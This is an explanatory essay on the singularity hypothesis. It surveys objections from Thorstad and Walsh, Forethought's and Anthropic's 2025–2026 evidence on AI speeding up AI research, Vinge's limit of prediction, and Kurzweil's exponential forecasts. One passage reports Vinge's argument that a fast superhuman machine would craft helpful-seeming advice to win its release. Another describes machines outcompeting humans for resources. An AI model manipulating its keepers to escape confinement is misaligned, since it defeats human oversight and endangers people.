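The philosopher David Thorstad sets out the most systematic doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He mainly disputes the accelerating growth. He says such a large claim needs strong evidence, but its supporters have mostly offered short, informal arguments. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part,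 and that physical resources run out. He adds that decades of exponential growth in computing power have brought something closer to linear gains in what machines can do.

For the claim about ideas, he draws on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But over the period they studied, a little more than forty years, density doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips had been designing chips, with nothing else in short supply, returns of that size would have put r well above 1. Ideas can become steadily harder to find and still come fast enough for an explosion, so the objection needs an estimate of r for AI research.

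The bottleneck objection is stronger, because it applies even where ideas are plentiful. A defender can reply that more capable researchers would choose their experiments better, run smaller ones and waste fewer chips. This is plausible and would temporarily raise *a*, but it is no reason to think *a* would stay near 1 as the machines became thousands of times faster than the experiments.

### Walsh's list

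Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives six arguments against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). He still predicts that machines with superhuman intelligence are only 30 or 40 years away, but he thinks people may have to "painfully" program much of that intelligence themselves. In his view, Good's ultraintelligent machine could therefore exist without the explosion Good predicted.

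Two of Walsh's six arguments are about what intelligence is. The first is that faster hardware is not enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, an example he adapts from Vinge. This counts against Solomonoff's version only if the machines start below the level at which they can do the research. A machine that could already do an engineer's work would get more done if it ran faster. Walsh's other argument is that human intelligence is nothing special. He places it on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and sees no reason for a tipping point at the human level. Defenders answer that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what they set out to prove, since people may be clever enough to build a superhuman machine that is still not clever enough to start a runaway. The two sides disagree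 less here than they seem to, because Chalmers also allows that the process need not start at the human level.

Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. He calls this the "meta-intelligence" argument and considers it one of his strongest. A system that learns to recognise speech does not also learn to improve its learning algorithm. In 2016 he could write that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had not improved itself at all, and that human researchers had worked hard for every advance in it. The distinction still holds, but the deep learning example is out of date because AI systems now do a good deal of AI research.

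His argument from diminishing returns uses the halving series again. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, he points out, a system can improve itself infinitely many times without ever exceeding twice its original intelligence. He adds the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. In terms of the equation, both arguments are reasons to expect a low b. He gives no measurements, and neither does Chalmers, who replies that a 10 per cent gain in ability might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent, and that even limited gains in intelligence would have large effects if speed rose at the same time.

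Walsh's remaining two arguments concern hard limits. The first is that intelligence may have a ceiling, just as people in social groups seem able to maintain only a limited number of stable relationships, somewhere between 100 and 250. Walsh grants that there is no particular reason to think humans are near the ceiling, but he says it need not be far above them either. The second is that faster computers help very little with some problems. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time. These limits are real, but they apply to the worst cases, and Walsh concedes that AI mostly works by finding good enough answers to problems nobody can solve exactly. To stop an intelligence explosion early, the limits would have to apply to the design of AI systems not far above the human level, and nobody has shown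 that they do.

### What would grow, and who would notice

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured as a number. Walsh and Chalmers both observe that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Exponential growth, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite, but it disappears on a scale with a maximum. Replacing I in the explosive column with 1 − 1/I, which can never exceed 1, turns the same history into a smooth rise from 0 to 0.75 in year 10 and 1 in year 20.

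In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who largely agrees with Chalmers about the prospects for a singularity, formally defines intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, which is reached by an ideal agent called AIXI that no real computer could run. It could therefore rise very far above the human level but could not become infinite.

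Chalmers tries to do without a general scale. His argument needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the things people care about. If better programmers can build still better programmers, and programming skill correlates with skill in science, then skill in science grows explosively too. The correlation is an assumption, and it may hold for some abilities but not others. Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

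Hutter also asks who would experience an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever better computers, with ordinary people watching from outside. In what he calls an inward explosion, the society turns a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers. The people outside can follow events for a while, then only by recording them and playing them back slowly, and before long not at all. Hutter draws on information theory to argue that an advanced society that wasted no memory might look like noise, because data compressed as far as possible is indistinguishable from random noise. In an outward explosion, the computers spread and take up more and more matter. People would certainly notice, because they would be competing with the machines for resources and losing.

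The software minds might notice less than one would expect. If their thoughts and their entire world speed up by the same factor, a day still feels like a day, and the only sign is that everything outside seems to slow down. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither the software minds nor the people outside experience one. The puzzle arises partly because his set-up seals the machines off in a world of their own. AI companies sell the work of their systems to the public, so an explosion in their research would show up in products long before it became incomprehensible. But his question does show that even a near-vertical rise in machine intelligence could change people's world a little, a great deal, or beyond recognition.

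### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Until recently nobody could test any of this, because AI systems did no meaningful AI research. Existing estimates cover either the returns once machines do all the research or the current strength of the feedback.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried the former in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought. They assumed that AI systems do all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. They measured returns by how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If research output rises in proportion to software efficiency, this corresponds roughly to an exponent r of 1.2 in the equation above, with a range from −0.5 to 1.7.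 The central estimate is just above the threshold for an explosion, and the range extends from rapid stagnation to steep hyperbolic growth.

They also guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that such feedback would pack more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would pack in more than ten. Progress in their model stays finite because they assume software efficiency has a limit. The historical data behind these numbers come from human researchers whose supply of chips was growing, so applying them to machine researchers with a fixed supply takes a good deal of judgement.

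In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate the work. Even if the figure is accurate, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before. Doubling the pace this way would require machines to do half of the work instantly.

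The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety report released with the model the same month, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is consistent with that calculation. This finding is also self-reported. A company has some interest in appearing ahead and some in appearing safe, and it is hard to say which way the two would bias the result.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) studied the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and found it "not currently strong enough" to cause an explosion. This does not contradict Forethought's central estimate, which applies when machines do all the research. While people still do most of it, improving the machines raises only part of the output, so *a* is small. As the machines' share grows, *a* should rise towards a limit set by the supply of chips and the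 time for experiments, though nobody has measured that limit.

A growth rate that kept rising while staff and chips stayed the same would be evidence that r is above 1. Faster progress alone would not be enough, because AI companies also buy more chips and hire more people every year, which speeds up research without any feedback from the machines.

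## Vinge's singularity as a limit of prediction

Vinge was more concerned with how ultraintelligent machines would affect forecasting than with how they would affect the pace of invention, which was Good's subject. He argued that nobody can foresee what will happen once minds more intelligent than people make the important decisions. He came to this idea through a practical difficulty in writing fiction.

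### The story nobody could write

Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The link makes him about as clever as a person, so a human author can write him. The obvious sequel would give a human the same link. Vinge later recalled that when he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

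An author can easily make a character quicker or better informed than himself, because he can look things up and spend a week on a reply that the character makes in a second. But he can't give the character a better idea than he could have himself. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* describes several ways novelists have worked around this problem. Some tell the story through animals or through people left out of the change. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge keeps his characters in suspended time while the rest of humanity vanishes.

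Vinge told Strange Horizons that he first called the change a singularity in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He first used the term in print in a short column for *Omni* in January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* has no earlier example of this sense. In the column, he called the coming transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He said it already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

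A black hole's horizon would have suited that meaning better, but in 1998 Vinge gave another reason for the name. A singularity is also a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. He said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

### The paper for NASA

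The fullest statement of the idea is a paper for a symposium at a NASA research centre in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the meeting was about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge (1993), one of four keynote speakers, told it that the human era would probably end within a few decades. He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

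- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady rate at which hardware had improved for decades. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, but came to doubt this because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite and would have instincts for deadly competition that a mind built from nothing might lack.

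By any of these routes, something other than ordinary people would drive progress. Vinge expected progress to become much faster, partly because of Good's intelligence explosion. He thought Good had avoided the explosion's most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge compared the change to "the rise of human life on Earth". He reasoned that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because it tests each variation on living creatures. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran these simulations at far higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

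The analogy supports Vinge's claim about the size of the change better than his claim about its speed. He suggested that the world might be in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two, or even a day or two. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time an observer might have seen it as just another large mammal living in small groups. So a new kind of mind can exist for a long time before it transforms the planet. Machines could spread much faster than early humans did, but the comparison gives no reason to think they would do so in months.

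Vinge also argued that if the singularity was possible, people could not prevent it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. His argument does not fully support that claim. Competition is a good reason to expect one country's ban to fail, but governments that were all terrified would have a reason to agree on a ban and inspect one another. Whether they could enforce it would depend on how easy it was to hide a project, which Vinge did not discuss.

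Vinge was equally doubtful that a superhuman machine could be kept confined. He argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of subjective time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to its release. He called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would be qualitatively better, and he thought the world after the singularity would depend on such minds. An author with enough time can imitate a weakly superhuman mind, but cannot imitate a strongly superhuman one.

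The paper contains two forecasts. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years". That period ended in March 2023, and no one had produced a mind generally superior to people's. The argument that the means existed by then and only needed more chips could be used to defend almost any date. Vinge is more careful in the body of the paper, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. There he says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the rest of the forecast cannot fail until the end of 2030.

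### Predicting a more intelligent mind

In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge explained that after the singularity "the creative impetus would not be from us", so that the future would be in some sense unknowable. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. After the singularity, minds more intelligent than people make the decisions that shape the world.
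2. To predict what a mind will decide, one has to work out whatever it works out.
3. Anybody who could do that would be as intelligent as that mind.
4. So people cannot predict its decisions, or the world that results from them.

Chess shows that this limit applies to a stronger player's moves but not to the result. A person who always knew which move the best program would play could play just as well by making that move, so nobody weaker than the program can predict all its moves. But anyone can predict that it will win. As the gap in skill widens, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the moves harder to foresee. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above should score 99 per cent.

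Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who took part in a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, later made the same point using the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose a weak player watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster and tries to guess each move. He can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he would guess the same way for both players. He can use his belief that Kasparov is stronger to predict who will win, but not to predict particular moves.

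This kind of prediction is possible in chess because the rules fix the players' goal and allow only three results. Somebody forecasting the actions of a superintelligence would have to know its goals and be able to describe the outcome. A medieval merchant who knew that his descendants would want to be rich could not have predicted a stock-market index fund, because he had no idea that such a thing could exist.

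The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate in 1998 to get Vinge's idea of the singularity examined properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In the debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence their values. Superintelligences with advanced technology could then make the world fit those values, so a forecaster should ask what their makers are likely to want.

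This works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also accepted that people might know a machine's values but be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy those values. Even so, his reply implies that how far ahead people can predict depends at least as much on whether they know the machine's values as on how intelligent it is.

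Bostrom also pointed out that if the strong version of Vinge's claim is true and nothing about the world after the singularity can be known, people have no reason to try to make it go well, since they cannot tell which actions would help. Vinge himself departed from the strong version in his 1993 paper, where he named human extinction as one possible outcome and expected the new minds to merge, copy themselves and communicate far faster than people can speak.

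Some constraints would apply to any mind. In his comment on Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen noted that a superintelligence could not signal faster than light or build a device to copy unknown quantum states. Bostrom added that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Vinge granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could ever reach. Such limits rule out some futures but leave an enormous range of others open.

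Hal Finney, a programmer whose posts appear in a selection from the mailing list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), argued that even an insect can predict some human behaviour. A butterfly that flies away from large animals acts on a crude but working model of people, and lice and cockroaches have done well out of living with humans. By analogy, people might predict a superintelligence in the few respects that mattered to them. But Finney chose successful insects, and even their instincts did not prepare them for insecticides, which shows that a model can work for thousands of years and then fail the first time the more intelligent party does something new.

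Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly, whereas people can already reason abstractly about many possible kinds of mind. He expected the view ahead to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than end at what Vinge had called "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. But Hanson's point is mainly about understanding, which is easier than prediction. A student can follow a proof he could never have found, and people might likewise understand a superintelligence's inventions once somebody explained them, without having foreseen any.

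Vinge ended up defending a much weaker claim than he had in 1995, when he told *Wired*, in an interview logged by the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that things would be "completely unknowable". His intuition still favoured that claim, but he now argued only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, since every large change makes prediction harder. But Vinge's argument still gives a reason to expect superhumans to make it harder than earlier changes did, because earlier forecasters only had to guess what other people would think of.

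### Whether anyone reaches the limit

Another contributor to the list, Michael Lorrey, doubted that the singularity would ever arrive. He wrote that as people and their tools improve, people can also imagine more, so the limit moves ahead of them. Someone who had never encountered modern technology might find the internet of 1998 incomprehensible, but its daily users did not feel they had passed a singularity.

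If people can foresee events with reasonable confidence for thirty years, the limit of prediction lies in 2023 for someone living in 1993 and in 2053 for someone living in 2023, so nobody ever reaches it. For the limit to stay at a fixed date, foresight has to shrink by one year every year until none is left. That could happen if something due on that date would upset all later predictions, as the creation of superhuman intelligence would on Vinge's account. The event would then be the creation of that intelligence, not the limit, which depends on who is predicting and would differ between an AI researcher and a farmer.

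Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would more accurately call the change a horizon. He kept "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because it was not clear that they would still be the same person afterwards. One could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but nobody would say that the embryo had merely travelled past its old horizon.

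Those are reasons to think the change would be large, but the size of a change is separate from its predictability. The result of a coin toss is unpredictable even when it changes nothing, and astronomers can predict the death of the Sun, which will change everything on Earth. Bostrom asked what people should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely rapid, but the results turned out to be predictable. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling. Vinge's definition requires both superhuman minds and a loss of understanding, so it would not count a fully predictable superintelligence as a singularity.

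The date of the singularity might also be unclear. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge described a "soft takeoff" that lasts for years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. He also recalled that an audience member at the 1982 conference thought one version, in which people and machines together form a kind of superorganism, had happened centuries ago.

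### If the singularity does not happen

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term planning impractical. If no singularity occurs, he argued, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

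Vinge considered software the most plausible point of failure. In this scenario, programmers never learn to use the power of new hardware, and ever larger projects collapse. Demand for faster chips then disappears, and manufacturers stop improving them even though physics would allow further gains. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly computer enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

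Vinge offered three scenarios for what might follow over tens of thousands of years. In one, the nuclear powers return to mutual assured destruction and eventually fight. In another, the Golden Age, population falls peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down, and it recovers each time. He thought the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and saw self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope for long-term survival. To make them possible, he wanted the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, cut at least tenfold.

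The three scenarios contradict one another, and Vinge's refrain was "Who knows?" He could describe these futures because people much like us would live in them, but he could not say which would happen. People already cannot foresee the distant future, and the singularity would also take away their ability to list the possibilities.

Vinge had also suggested an early sign of which future was coming. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against a singularity if software remained a matter of deterministic engineering. He would bet on one if builders of very powerful systems turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, and in that case people might, within ten or fifteen years, best describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals. Engineers now train the leading AI systems, which are neural networks, instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they buy more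 chips for training every year. By his test, this is evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, but it doesn't settle whether training can produce a mind superior to people's in every field.

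## Kurzweil's singularity as the outcome of exponential trends

Vinge based his date for the singularity on the steady improvement of computer hardware but declined to say much about what would follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early systems for reading print aloud and recognising speech, started from the same trend and made more detailed forecasts. He dates the singularity to 2045 and predicts a billionfold expansion of intelligence as people merge with their machines. He developed the theory in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a 2001 essay, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which made the idea widely known.

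### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage provides the tools for building the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips, so progress speeds up. Better products also attract more money, which speeds it up further.

Any single technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near some limit. Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to a different approach, a change he calls a paradigm shift, and overall growth continues. His main evidence is a set of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, compared by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2000. Electromechanical calculators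 gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

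dW/dt = cW

which is ordinary exponential growth, the case r = 1 in the equation for Good's explosion. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = cN(t)W

The solution is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. It climbs much faster than an exponential but still has a finite value at every date. (The solution Kurzweil prints is a different curve, the exponential of t², though the formula he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

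Kurzweil calls the link between computing power (V) and knowledge (W) conservative, because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. If each addition to knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, the model would make V proportional to 1/(t₀ − t) even with constant spending. That is von Foerster's hyperbola, which reaches infinity at t₀, whereas Kurzweil's cautious simplification keeps V finite.

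Kurzweil is less cautious about the word "law". According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he presents the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. He wrote that stopping it would mean repealing capitalism. But the trend in computing depends on manufacturers continuing to invest, and Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams scenario shows how they might lose their reason to invest.

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

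Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023 and to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains in 2049. The first date was too early, since a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2023 did a few hundred trillion low-precision calculations per second, tens of times fewer than he predicted.

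Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods, and argued that scanners and brain models were also improving exponentially. In the 2005 book he expected the software by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. He has a public bet on the 2029 prediction.

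The calculation for 2045 is separate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. The brains of everyone alive perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second in total.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. One year's new machines will then match all human brains together.
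3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so one year's new machines will exceed all human brains a billion times over.

Kurzweil does not count the early 2030s as the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will still be too small. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why matching all human brains would not transform society but exceeding them a billion times would. The factor of a billion is also arbitrary, because Kurzweil chose the year when a thousand dollars of computing would match all human brains, and a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. On his lower figure for the early 2030s, reaching that level by 2045 would take about thirty doublings in a dozen years, or one every five months.

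Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reports an interview in which Kurzweil repeated both dates and the billionfold gain. By the time he published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, he was working at Google. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he still predicted 2029 and 2045 and expected microscopic robots to connect brains to computers, but that he now predicted a millionfold gain. A millionfold gain takes ten fewer doublings than a billionfold gain, so on the old curve it should have arrived several years before 2045. Either Kurzweil now expects slower growth, or he never meant the multiple as an exact measure.

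### A chosen level on a smooth curve

Kurzweil says his singularity is not a mathematical one. In the 2001 essay he wrote that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth only looks like a break to people with present-day minds. He describes the singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve, and in 2005 he thought the world was reaching the "knee", where the curve starts to rise steeply. But where an exponential seems to bend or turn vertical depends on where the chart ends. On a chart of ten doublings, the curve seems flat until about the seventh. On a chart of twenty, it seems flat until about the seventeenth, and the tenth is too small to see.

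In a question-and-answer text about the book, Kurzweil gives a different kind of threshold, saying the singularity will come when progress is too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. That could be a real turning point, but it depends on the limits of human minds, which the calculation for 2045 does not measure.

Under this definition, Vinge's limit of prediction applies only to people who do not merge with machines. Kurzweil also thinks that present-day people can reason abstractly about life beyond the limit, and he describes it in detail. He predicts that people will spend most of their time in virtual reality, and that by 2099 machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He expects the superhuman minds to use a trivial part of their capacity to look after those who remain biological.

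Vinge would have asked how anyone could know what such minds will want. Kurzweil answered that they would grow out of human civilisation and remain part of it. Bostrom made a similar argument but allowed that the makers might give the machines the wrong values. Kurzweil warned about runaway self-copying robots and engineered diseases, but he treated the new minds' goodwill as likely.

### The chart of milestones

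Kurzweil also claims that the pace of progress in general, not only in computing, doubles every decade. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years. Applying each decade's final pace to the whole decade gives about 20,000.) Engineers can measure calculations per dollar, but nobody has a unit for progress in general, so Kurzweil relies on the dates of major events.

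A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration.

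The layout of the chart produces much of that line. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since the event, because the next milestone has already happened. A milestone from fifty years ago must have a gap of fifty years or less, whatever the pace of history. Ancient milestones could have short gaps too, but only if the list included many of them. A list with one event every million years would give a flat line, but it would need about 4,000 entries to cover the history of life.

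Kurzweil's chart lists recent events in finer detail than distant ones. It has separate entries for the computer and the personal computer, which are only a few decades apart. But it has no entries for the more than 200 million years between the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, and the first reptiles, although plants and animals colonised the land in that time. A forty-year-old woman who plotted her birth, her first job, her last house move and this morning's phone call in the same way would get a similar line, even if her life had not accelerated.

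Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, so he plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, such as listing recent events in finer detail than ancient ones.

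Two of the fifteen lists came from Modis, whose milestones Korotayev later fitted with a hyperbola. Modis merged events from thirteen lists into 28 milestones and notes that their dates generally represent averages of clustered events. Averaging reduces the effect of disagreements between lists but does not remove any bias they share.

Modis nevertheless became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalled that he had once thought he was the first to discover the pattern, and that the BBC programme *Horizon* had found even his own work on it "too speculative". He ranked Kurzweil's book among the most serious on the subject but called this kind of work "para-science" because it lacked defined terms, verified data and estimates of uncertainty. The lack of uncertainty estimates is especially damaging for the chart. Nobody knows to within tens of thousands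 of years when spoken language began, yet the chart shows it as a single point, with an exact gap before the next event.

### S-curves and the complexity brake

Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. On the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is that same percentage below the original exponential. The gap is hard to detect at 1 per cent but visible by 10 per cent, when only tenfold growth remains. Modis takes the 10 per cent point to be the "knee" in Kurzweil's exponential curves, so he expects computing and other trends to grow by only about another factor of ten.

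This conclusion requires evidence that growth has started to slow. While growth still looks exponential, the theory of S-curves cannot be used to tell whether the ceiling is a hundred or a trillion times the current level. Modis offers some evidence of a slowdown. For example, he says US economic output no longer grows exponentially. But Kurzweil already accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He and Modis disagree about whether another technology will always take over.

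The historian Michael Bess raises a different objection, to the growth itself. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the next fourteen years, and the same amount again in the seven after that. In *Appendix L*, Bess continues this series and finds it absurd, because if each step took half as long as the last, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's figures loosely summarize his rule, which is that the pace of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, the steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's objection therefore applies to the summary rather than the rule, though it is still an open question how long such growth can last in practice.

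The best-known criticism came in October 2011 from Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that scientists could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045. They argued that the first would be slowed by the "complexity brake", the growing need for specialised knowledge, an idea Walsh later borrowed. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer's billions of identical transistors. Evolution has shaped each brain structure for a particular job, so neuroscientists may have to work out the structures one by one. Better scanners would then produce exponentially more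 data, but understanding would grow much more slowly.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. He argued against the brake that the brain cannot contain as much separate design as Allen supposed, because the instructions for growing it fit in the human genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, or roughly 50 million after compression, and the brain's share is smaller still. Most of the brain's complexity must therefore come from repeating and adjusting a limited number of patterns. This argument limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be very hard to understand, and these work only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to carry them out. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointed out in response to Allen that people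 can scan and simulate a system they do not understand.

AI researchers have since made most of their progress by the third route. They train neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they understand only part of how the trained networks work. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not stop this progress. Kurzweil was wrong to expect that copying the brain would be the leading approach. He came closer in 2001, when he forecast in passing that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and that engineers could then have them read all the world's literature.

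### The record of his predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many forecasts for specific years, so they can be checked. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) also reports a less rigorous second grading by volunteers on the website Youtopia. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

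| Year predicted | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

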